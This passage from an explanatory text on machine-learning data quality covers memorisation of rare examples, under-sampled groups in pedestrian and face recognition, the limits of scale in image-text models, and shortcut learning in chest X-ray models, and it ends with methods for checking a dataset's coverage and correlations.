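τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over subpopulations. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once in n examples is nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared exactly once. If most of these single examples are very rare outliers, τ₁ is tiny and ignoring them adds little error.

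His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples. The subpopulation frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the expected error. With ten equally common classes, a model that guessed on all of these examples would be right a tenth of the time, so the increase in error is about 0.9 × 17% × 0.47, or 7 percentage points. The best achievable error in this setting is about 15%.

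A model has to memorise these examples to fit them. Feldman counts a label as memorised if including the example in training greatly raises the probability that the model gives it that label. Methods that limit memorisation should therefore reduce accuracy. One such method is differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example on the finished model. Feldman cites a network trained this way on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, which reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same network without the limit. The theory also predicts that accuracy will fall more for less frequent groups.

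The argument depends on the assumption that the learner cannot predict the label of a rare subpopulation from the rest of the data. This is doubtful for the scooter rider, whose head and shoulders resemble those of other people. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports later experiments that support the theory in image classification and language processing, but finds it unclear how far some of the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. It also notes that memorisation can do harm where many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features.

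### Rarity and difficulty

Low counts and high error often occur together, but the low count is not necessarily the cause. Night frames, for example, would be harder than day frames even if a dataset had equal numbers of both, because a dark image contains less information about the person in it.

Zhioua and Binkytė use a standard decomposition that helps to separate the two. For squared loss, the average error on a group of examples is

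error = noise + bias + variance.

Noise is the part of the error that no model could remove, such as the error on a figure too dark to register on the sensor. The other two terms describe what would happen if engineers collected many training sets and trained a model on each. Bias is how far the models' average prediction would be from the best possible one, and variance is how widely the individual models' predictions would scatter around that average. Adding examples of a group mainly reduces variance. It doesn't reduce noise, and it may not reduce bias if the network is unsuited to the content.

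In an invented example, a detector is trained on 10,000 frames, 100 of them taken at night. Its error with n training frames is 10% + 300%/√n at night and 1% + 100%/√n otherwise, which gives the same rates as the earlier example, 40% at night and 2% otherwise. If the engineers collect another 9,800 night frames, so that both conditions have 9,900, the error at night falls to about 13%. That removes most of the gap, but the detector is still more than six times as likely to make an error on a night frame. Real learning curves may have a different shape, although Zhioua and Binkytė cite earlier work that also assumes a power law.

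They also found that when a training set is extremely small or lopsided, the variance becomes large enough to change conclusions about which group a model treats worse. A single trained model is therefore weak evidence about a rare group, since a second model trained on another sample of the same size might treat a different group worse.

Rare content can also be easy, as snow often was for the detector trained on JAAD.

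### Children, women and skin tone in pedestrian detection

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how hard it is to attribute a performance gap to the training data. The team tested four general object detectors and four specialised pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images. Two annotators marked the apparent age and gender of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. For skin tone, the team used existing labels for one of its four datasets.

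The first version reported that the detectors' miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. A 2024 revision, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, confirmed the first result and withdrew the second. Its average miss rates are as follows.

| Group | Labelled people | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
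| Adults | 19,524 | 23.75% |
| Children | 591 | 43.89% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.32% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.52% |
| Light-skinned people | 2,724 | 30.15% |
| Dark-skinned people | 789 | 29.71% |

In the revised version, the detectors missed light-skinned people more often by 0.44 points, a difference that is not statistically significant. Both versions list the same eight detectors and the same numbers of labelled people, so the change probably comes from how the team ran or scored the detectors. Anyone who cites the original title as evidence of a skin-tone gap is relying on a result that the revised version no longer supports.

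There is much stronger evidence of a gap between children and adults, which was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Faster R-CNN, one of the better detectors overall, missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children. At night, the average miss rate rose to 63.20% for children, compared with 37.72% for adults, but the figure for children is based on a small sample, as the largest set of night images has only 68 children.

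Children make up about 3% of the people with age labels, so under-sampling is an obvious possible reason that detectors miss them. Li and colleagues suggest another, which is that children occupy smaller boxes in the image and small boxes carry less information. They found that no box for a child, or for a person the detectors missed, was taller than 400 pixels. The JAAD results support this explanation, since the people who appeared smallest had the highest miss rates. Both causes may contribute. Comparing children with adults of the same height in pixels would help to separate them, as would counting the children in each detector's training set.

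The results for women show the risk of relying on counts. The largest set of night images contains 1,318 labelled women and 1,265 labelled men, yet seven of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often in it. In daylight there was almost no difference. The training sets may have a different balance from these test images, but this collection would have passed a check for equal numbers of men and women.

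### Faces, X-rays and kidney injury

The best-known evidence of unequal error comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing benchmarks consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru built one from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The systems' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Measuring error by gender alone or by skin type alone would have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women.

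Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. The improvement shows that the gap was not inherent to the task. Zhioua and Binkytė cite *Gender Shades* as a famous example of bias from limited samples. That reading is plausible, but the auditors tested finished products and could not inspect the training data.

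In medicine, the neglected group often has no label of its own, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) called hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) covers cases that differ in appearance and urgency, and a good average can conceal failure on one kind. The team found relative performance differences of over 20% on clinically important subsets. One chest X-ray model had an area under the curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model was weakest on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. The model may also have used the drain as a shortcut, which would make this an unintended correlation too.

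DeepMind's model for predicting acute kidney injury was trained on the records of US veterans, most of them men. To test whether the shortage of women mattered, Cao and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the model with a similar population. It predicted kidney injury less well in women than in men, both among veterans and at a large academic hospital. They then updated the model with data from the hospital, where the sexes were balanced. This largely closed the gap for the hospital's patients, as one would expect if a shortage of women had caused it. Among veterans, however, the model remained worse for women, so the researchers concluded that sample size alone could not explain the difference. Female veterans may differ from other female patients in ways that balanced data from elsewhere do not capture.

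### Whether scale cures the fault

If the problem is a shortage of examples, a large enough dataset might solve it. Models that learn from pictures and captions on the web are the best test of this, since their datasets run to billions of pairs. CLIP, the best-known design, learns to match images with text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with captions such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because it requires no labelled examples prepared for the test.

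Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, asked how much the models had in fact already seen. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted the training pairs in which both the image and the caption contained each concept. Across 34 models and five training datasets, performance followed the logarithm of this count:

performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples).

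Each tenfold increase in examples therefore brings roughly the same gain. If that gain were 10 points, raising accuracy on a concept from 40% to 70% would take a thousand times as many examples. The relation held after the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images.

More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The datasets also tended to lack the same concepts. Their concept frequencies correlated at between 0.63 and 0.97, even though they had been collected and cleaned in different ways, so combining web collections would leave most of the gaps in place. The team gathered new test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. On these images, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet,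 a standard test of common objects. Part of that drop may be because the rare concepts are harder to identify, since people also struggle to tell one small brown snake from another. The larger models narrowed the gap, gaining about 1.58 points on the rare concepts for each point on ImageNet.

A correlation between count and performance does not prove that the count is the cause. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it describes an intervention that shows the model rare concepts more often during training. The resulting model beat a standard one on rare concepts after training on half as many samples, and lost very little on common ones. Some frequent classes still scored badly, so frequency does not fully explain performance.

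*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested the effect of scale directly by comparing models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. The smaller sets were random samples of the largest, so all three had roughly the same proportions of common and rare content, and every model processed the same total number of examples. For the largest model, going from 10 to 100 billion pairs lowered the error on ImageNet only from 25.6% to 24.9%. On a task that involved identifying where household photographs from around the world were taken, the error fell from 59.1% to 53.7%. Performance on rare languages also improved. Scale helps most with rare content, as the theory of under-sampling predicts, because common content already had enough examples.

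Training on more data did not help with correlations. When the largest model had to choose between the labels "male" and "female" for random images, it chose "male" 86.8% of the time after training on 1 billion pairs and 86.6% after 100 billion. Its associations between gender and occupation did not weaken either. The invented dataset of a million crops had the same problem. Wang and colleagues also report that scale reduced the differences in accuracy between income levels and regions, but their figures for income are mixed. The income gap shrank for the smallest model, grew slightly for the middle one and hardly changed for the largest.

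Some content stays scarce at any scale because people have no reason to write it down. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) call this reporting bias in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. Someone who posts a picture of a dog and a cat will not mention which is on the left, or that the picture contains no parrots. In LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion captioned web images, they estimate that 0.1% of captions describe a spatial relation visible in the picture and 0.1% contain a negation.

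Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million. Yet CLIP models trained on LAION scored between 26% and 31% on a four-way test of spatial relations, where guessing scores 25%. On negation they scored about 12%, well below chance, because they tended to ignore the word "not". Across 32 models, more data and larger networks did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning, and improved negation very little. Two million examples would be ample for recognising a goldfish, but "left of" looks different with every pair of objects, so it may need many more examples or a different way of training.

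Kamath and colleagues could obtain the missing content by asking for it. With ordinary instructions, 2 of 100 captions contained a negation, compared with 52 when the instructions requested one. They also trained an existing model further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same quantity of ordinary data. The difference is small, but it separates the effect of content from that of quantity. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on spatial relations, so models can learn this skill, but their makers have not disclosed the training data responsible.

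## How a model learns an unintended correlation

A detector can miss people away from crossings even when the training algorithm works perfectly. In the invented dataset of 10,000 image crops, a crossing appears in 95% of the crops with a pedestrian and 5% of those without one. For some crops that show a person, predicting "no pedestrian" gives the highest accuracy across the dataset.

### The best classifier for the 10,000 crops

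Suppose a model can use two cues, whether a crossing is in view and whether something in the crop is shaped like a human body. Body shape agrees with the label in 90% of crops. In the other 10%, either a van hides most of the person or a statue has a human outline. Suppose also that body shape is equally reliable with and without a crossing, so the two cues are independent given the label.

Evidence from independent cues adds up when it is expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "pedestrian" divided by the probability of "no pedestrian":

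log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence from body shape + evidence from the crossing

The prior log-odds are zero because half the crops show a pedestrian. A body shape is nine times as common in crops with a pedestrian (90%) as in crops without one (10%), so it adds ln 9 = 2.20. A view without a crossing is 19 times as common in crops without a pedestrian (95%) as in crops with one (5%), so it subtracts ln 19 = 2.94. For a visible person with no crossing in view, the total is −0.75, which gives odds of 9/19, or a probability of 32%.

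Counting the crops gives the same result.

| Cues in the crop | With a pedestrian | Without a pedestrian | Log-odds | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body shape, crossing | 4,275 | 25 | 5.14 | 99.4% |
| Body shape, no crossing | 225 | 475 | −0.75 | 32% |
| No body shape, crossing | 475 | 225 | 0.75 | 68% |
| No body shape, no crossing | 25 | 4,275 | −5.14 | 0.6% |

The classifier with the fewest errors reports a pedestrian whenever the probability of one is above 50%, which here means whenever there is a crossing. It scores 95% overall but misses all 250 people away from crossings, including the 225 whose bodies are visible. A classifier that used body shape alone would score lower overall, but it would score 90% in every cell, and therefore also in a suburb where the crossing rule does no better than chance.

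The model fails this way because it fits the data it was given. Of the 700 crops with a body shape and no crossing, 475 contain no pedestrian, so "no pedestrian" is the most accurate prediction from those two cues. A larger network limited to the same cues could not do better. Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has a similar structure.

The outcome depends on which cue is more accurate. If a better camera raised the accuracy of body shape to 96%, body shape would add ln 24 = 3.18 to the log-odds, enough to outweigh the missing crossing, and the probability for a visible person away from a crossing would rise to 56%. Changing the data could have a similar effect with the original camera. If the crossing agreed with the label in 85% of crops instead of 95%, its absence would subtract only 1.73, and the probability would be 61%.

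It also depends on how bad each error is. A threshold of 50% treats a missed person and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is more than 19/9, or about 2.1, times as bad, the classifier should report a pedestrian even when the probability is only 32%. It would then find the 225 visible people away from crossings, but it would also raise 475 more false alarms, and its accuracy would fall to 92.5%. A lower threshold therefore finds some of the people the shortcut missed, but the classifier still reports a pedestrian at every empty crossing.

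### Why networks rely on cues they do not need

In most photographs, a person's appearance is much more reliable evidence than the 90% in this example. If body shape agreed with the label in every crop, an ideal classifier would not need the crossing. Real networks may still rely on such a cue, because training does not always find the ideal classifier.

One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone works except for polar bears, while shape works almost perfectly but requires a more complex rule.

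To test the idea, Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they could measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the labels as well as possible. For one feature, positive examples had values above 0.1 and negative examples had values below −0.1, so a boundary with one piece separated them. For a more complex feature, the two labels alternated across five bands, so the boundary needed four pieces. Either feature alone could predict every label.

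The team then shuffled one kind of feature at a time among the examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones hardly changed it. The same happened with images that stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, and the networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

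Another experiment made the simple feature less reliable by scattering a tenth of the examples around its boundary. A rule based on that feature could then score at most 95%, while the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature. With the 10,000 crops, the shortcut was the most accurate rule available, but here simplicity bias lowered accuracy even on test data that resembled the training data. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples, solved the problem.

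These experiments show that networks can ignore a better cue, but not how often they do so in ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues describe the wider implications as conjecture. Their measure of simplicity is hard to apply to street scenes. Painted stripes look more alike than people do, so a crossing may well be the simpler cue, but no one has counted the pieces in the boundary for either one. Without an independent measure, researchers risk calling a cue simple because a network relied on it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of this problem with a rigorous definition, but for networks much shallower than those in a pedestrian detector.

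Simplicity bias can also do harm without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this bias can widen the performance gap between groups even when the data are balanced, because some groups are more complex for the model than others.

A second explanation, gradient starvation, concerns the order in which a network learns. Each training example changes the model's weights through its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the loss. For the usual classification loss, the size is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so examples that the model already classifies correctly and confidently change the weights little.

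The effect can be calculated for a simple model that gives each cue one weight. Suppose body shape now indicates the correct label in all 10,000 crops, but the model learns to use the crossing first.

| Stage of training | Gradient for body shape |
|---|---|
| Start, with p = 0.5 for every crop | 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 |
| After the model has learnt the crossing | 9,500 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.95 = 950 |

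Once the model has learned to rely on crossings, the gradient that would increase the weight on body shape is 81% smaller. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the 500 crops that contradict the crossing rule. Without those exceptions, the model could become 99.9% confident from crossings alone, and the gradient would fall to 10. A large network may also memorise the 500 exceptions individually, which removes their contribution to the gradient without the network learning to recognise people.

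*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues, demonstrates the effect with two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly makes a straight line sufficient, and the network then uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training did not restore the curved boundary, and neither did other optimisers or architectures, or standard methods of preventing overfitting.

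Both mechanisms can produce shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) more broadly discusses the difference between the rule that engineers intended and the one the network learnt, whatever the cause.

More recent work suggests that the preference for simple rules is not fixed. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) links it to the ReLU, a function that many networks apply within each layer. The researchers used an algorithm to search for alternatives and found functions that worked better on several kinds of task, including some with shortcuts. But on ordinary image tasks, the best functions were nearly identical to the standard ones. Changing the network may therefore help in some cases, but it is not a general substitute for changing the data.

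### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

The best-known example of an unintended correlation is a poorly documented story about a network trained to find tanks. It supposedly learnt to recognise the weather instead, because the photographs with and without tanks were taken on different days. Versions of the story disagree about who built the network and which weather went with the tanks, and they do not trace back to a published experiment. Studies of chest X-rays provide much better evidence.

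For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

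Researchers trained networks on X-rays from the NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, then tested them on new X-rays. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

| Training data | Internal test | Mount Sinai or NIH, whichever was not in training | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
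| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The combined model's internal score rose to 0.931 because it was tested on comparisons between images from different hospitals, rather than because it had more training data. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

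To use this correlation, a network must be able to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have been enough, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the team divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image could each identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning or image compression may have left traces throughout the picture.

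Showing that a model can recognise a hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia models used that information, so the team tested whether they did. They assembled five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women. The groups differed only in how the cases were distributed between the two hospitals.

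| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. As the rates diverged, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is strong evidence that the correlation caused the gap, because the team kept the number of patients and the overall rate constant. It also shows that an internal test can be misleading, since the model that scored best on it scored worst in Indiana.

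The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain because the data from there included only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps with the interval for the lowest-scoring model (0.552 to 0.730). In the original comparison, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, although that difference could also be due to chance. Combining the data may have improved the model slightly while making it look much better than it was.

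### COVID-19 models that used markers and positioning

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained many X-ray models on hastily combined datasets. The positive images came from one source and the negative images from another, so almost any difference between the sources could predict the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach and examined what the networks learnt.

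Dataset I combined 112,120 COVID-negative images from the NIH with 408 images from an online collection drawn largely from figures in scientific papers. All the positive cases came from the online collection. Dataset II, meant to be a fairer test, combined 96,270 negative images from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, with 1,596 positive images from hospitals in the same region. The researchers trained models on each dataset and tested them on both.

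| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Random guessing scores 0.5, so the models trained on Dataset I lost about half of their advantage over guessing when DeGrave and colleagues tested them on Dataset II. The models trained on Dataset II lost about 60% of theirs when tested on Dataset I, even though both of Dataset II's sources came from one region. Those sources still differed in hospitals, dates and ways of taking the images.

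The team checked two other possible causes of the drop on external data. One was that the network was too complex, but simpler models did not narrow the gap, which counts against this explanation. The other was that the labels may have had different meanings. Published images tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have clear lungs. The gap remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted possible signs of COVID-19.

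The team then looked for the cues the model was using. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows and the markers for left and right. To test whether a marker affected the prediction, the team swapped the markers on a positive and a negative image. The log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86, about one in a million, to −0.01, or almost even odds. For the positive image they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which was still a confident prediction of COVID-19. Both changes were larger than nearly all the changes produced by swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

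The models also used patients' positioning. Shoulders tended to appear higher in the positive images, and when the team moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the log-odds rose from −11.24 to −4.77. These interventions are better evidence than a saliency map alone, because the team changed the suspected cue and measured the effect. The figures come from individual images, so they show that the models used these cues but not how much each contributed across the dataset.

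The networks could also detect real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate network to make negative images resemble positive ones, and it changed markers and borders but also made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 can do. However, the combined datasets contained other signals that were at least as effective as those in the lungs.

Scores on external data may still be too high. DeGrave and colleagues trained models to recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back, and these models worked well on both datasets. If either property correlates with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use it and still score well on external data. The team concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their COVID-19 models' performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly. They found that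 about half of the performance disappeared on external data and that some of the rest could have come from cues the datasets shared.

*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found similar failures in three published models. All three had AUCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, a public dataset widely used to develop such models, but they did clearly worse on external images and could not distinguish the classes in realistic hospital data. Clinicians who reviewed 500 saliency maps often found that the maps emphasized bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudiness in the lungs typical of COVID-19.

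Some models perform about as well on data from new sources. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the same source as its training data, and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three external datasets. The internal AUC is much lower than the 0.99 of the models that learned shortcuts. The result is also modest because the model found only about half of the positive cases at the chosen threshold. The similar scores don't rule out that the model relied on an unintended cue shared by all four datasets.

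### Where unintended correlations come from

The X-ray studies suggest several ways an irrelevant cue can become predictive. These often occur together, but they require different changes to the data.

Selection creates a correlation when different parts of a dataset have different rules for including examples. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients, which doctors order for people too unstable to go to the radiology department. Indiana's images all came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues considered this difference one likely reason pneumonia was so much more common at Mount Sinai. Engineers would make a similar selection if they filmed mostly at busy crossings because they needed pictures of people.

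Confounding occurs when a third factor affects both the label and the appearance of the example. DeGrave and colleagues cite sex as one such factor. If more men than women in a population have COVID-19, a model can improve its predictions by recognising male patients, even if the image contains no evidence of infection.

Labelling habits can make a label depend on who assigned it. For the Mount Sinai images, Zech and colleagues used software that marked an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels from the other hospitals were stricter. Identical X-rays from different hospitals could therefore receive different labels, and a network could reduce its training loss by recognising the hospital and adjusting its predictions to that hospital's labelling policy.

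Recording equipment can create a correlation even within one hospital. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. A network distinguished the two departments perfectly on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner was correlated with the pneumonia label. The researchers noticed the difference in equipment only after looking through the images by hand. A model built for a single hospital can learn a shortcut that fails when the hospital replaces a scanner.

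A dataset merged from several sources can contain all of these differences. In the COVID-19 datasets, the source of an image almost determined its label, so markers, cropping and patient position all became useful cues. DeGrave and colleagues note that researchers had assembled training data in the same way for CT scans and other medical tasks. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that each institution contribute both positive and negative cases, so that the institution alone would not determine the label.

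### When context is legitimate evidence

Some cues outside the object are legitimate. Radiologists interpret an X-ray with knowledge of the patient's symptoms and history, and Zech and colleagues point out that an X-ray alone is not enough to diagnose pneumonia. Drivers expect people near a crossing and may look more carefully there. Whether a correlation is unintended depends on the component's purpose and on whether the correlation will hold where people use the component.

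The hospital token shows nothing about the patient's lungs, and its link with pneumonia disappears at another hospital. Portable scanners are a harder case because sicker patients may have portable scans in almost every hospital, so a model that raised its estimate for such scans could do well on external tests. But the doctor who ordered the scan already knows that the patient is too ill to move. If the model is meant to report what the image shows about the lungs, repeating this information adds little. Zech and colleagues warn that models using such cues may generalise well and still have limited clinical value. A chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung raises the same problem.

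For a self-driving car, the answer can differ between components. The planner, which sets the car's speed, may reasonably slow the car near a crossing before anyone is visible, but the detector's job is to report whether a person is there. If both use the crossing as evidence, the car may count it twice. In the 10,000-crop example, the detector gives odds of 19 to 9 that a person is at an empty crossing, a probability of 68%. If the planner treated that output as independent evidence and applied the crossing's factor of 19 again, the odds would rise to about 40 to 1, or 98%.

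If engineers want the detector to use context, the context's weight should reflect the roads where the car will drive. If crossings agree with the label 95% of the time, as in training, the correct weight is 2.94. If they agree only 80% of the time on those roads, the correct weight is ln 4 = 1.39. The detector would then give a visible person away from a crossing a probability of 69% instead of 32%. Where crossings and people are unrelated, the weight should be zero.

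Even a stable correlation can be unsuitable for a safety task. If the car drove only in the city where the engineers filmed, and the proportions never changed, there would be no distribution shift. The best classifier would keep its 95% accuracy but still miss every person away from a crossing. It would therefore fail a requirement to detect each pedestrian in the car's path, because correct answers at crossings do not compensate for missing a person elsewhere.

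## Finding gaps and unintended correlations in a dataset

A team can look for gaps and unintended correlations before training, using the labels and recorded attributes, and again after training, using the network's errors. The checks before training take fewer resources and do not depend on which network the team trains, but they cover only recorded attributes.

### Counting cells and pairs of values

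The simplest check is to count the images in each cell, using a list of attributes and the records attached to the images. The list should come from the ODD rather than the records, because if nobody filmed in fog, the weather records will not include it. A full count soon becomes impractical, as with the 16,856 cells in the road-sign example, so *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends test cases that cover the essential scenarios in the design.

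Combinatorial coverage reduces the work by checking every pair or triple of values instead of every full combination. Suppose engineers record three properties of each crop, with two values each. There are eight full combinations and 12 pairs of values, and these four crops contain all 12 pairs:

| Crop | Pedestrian | Crossing | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | day |
| B | yes | no | night |
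| C | no | yes | night |
| D | no | no | day |

The saving grows quickly. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, give an example with 20 driving conditions. At three values each, these produce 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (There are 30,780 triples, although the paper prints 10,260.)

The result is the percentage of valid pairs that appear in the data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a variant that gives the percentage of combinations in one dataset that are absent from another. If a month of driving produced 1,500 different pairs and 60 of them never occurred in the training data, the result would be 4%. The variant is useful for a car already on trial because the engineers do not need to know every valid combination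 in advance.

Covering every pair of factor values still leaves gaps. None of the four crops shows a person away from a crossing in daylight. According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial testing is based on the assumption that most failures involve only a few factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) gives an example of a failure that involves three. A detector found both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When the car and the trousers were white, it missed the car. When the engineers then changed the type of car, it found the car but missed the pedestrian.

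Claims of full coverage also need checking. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, reports that 25 scenarios cover every pair of values in one group of tests. Its list for that group includes six pedestrian types and five crossing angles, which make 30 pairs. Each scenario can cover only one of these pairs, so 25 scenarios are too few unless some pairs count as invalid.

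Engineers must also divide continuous quantities into bands, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes. The SMIRK scenarios treat 25 to 50 metres as one band, so a single person at 26 metres counts as covering the whole band.

Ordinary coverage counts a pair as covered once it appears, so the 10,000 crops score 100% for label and crossing. Cheng and colleagues let engineers set a minimum number for each combination. With a minimum of 1,000 per cell, the two large cells count for 1,000 each and the two small ones for 250 each, for a total of 2,500 out of 4,000, or 62.5%. A million crops in the same proportions would score 100%, although the crossing would predict the label just as well as before. Coverage is therefore a poor test for correlations. It does find shortages, and *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work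 in which a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model.

### Measuring dependence on the label

Mutual information measures how much an attribute, A, reduces uncertainty about the label, Y:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H is entropy, which for two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Half of the 10,000 crops show a pedestrian, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once we know whether a crossing is in view, the probability of a pedestrian is 95% or 5%, and the entropy is 0.29 bits in either case. The mutual information is therefore 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, which shows a strong correlation between crossings and pedestrians. In the version with 200 night crops, darkness has zero mutual information with the label, so this measure does not reveal the shortage of night crops.

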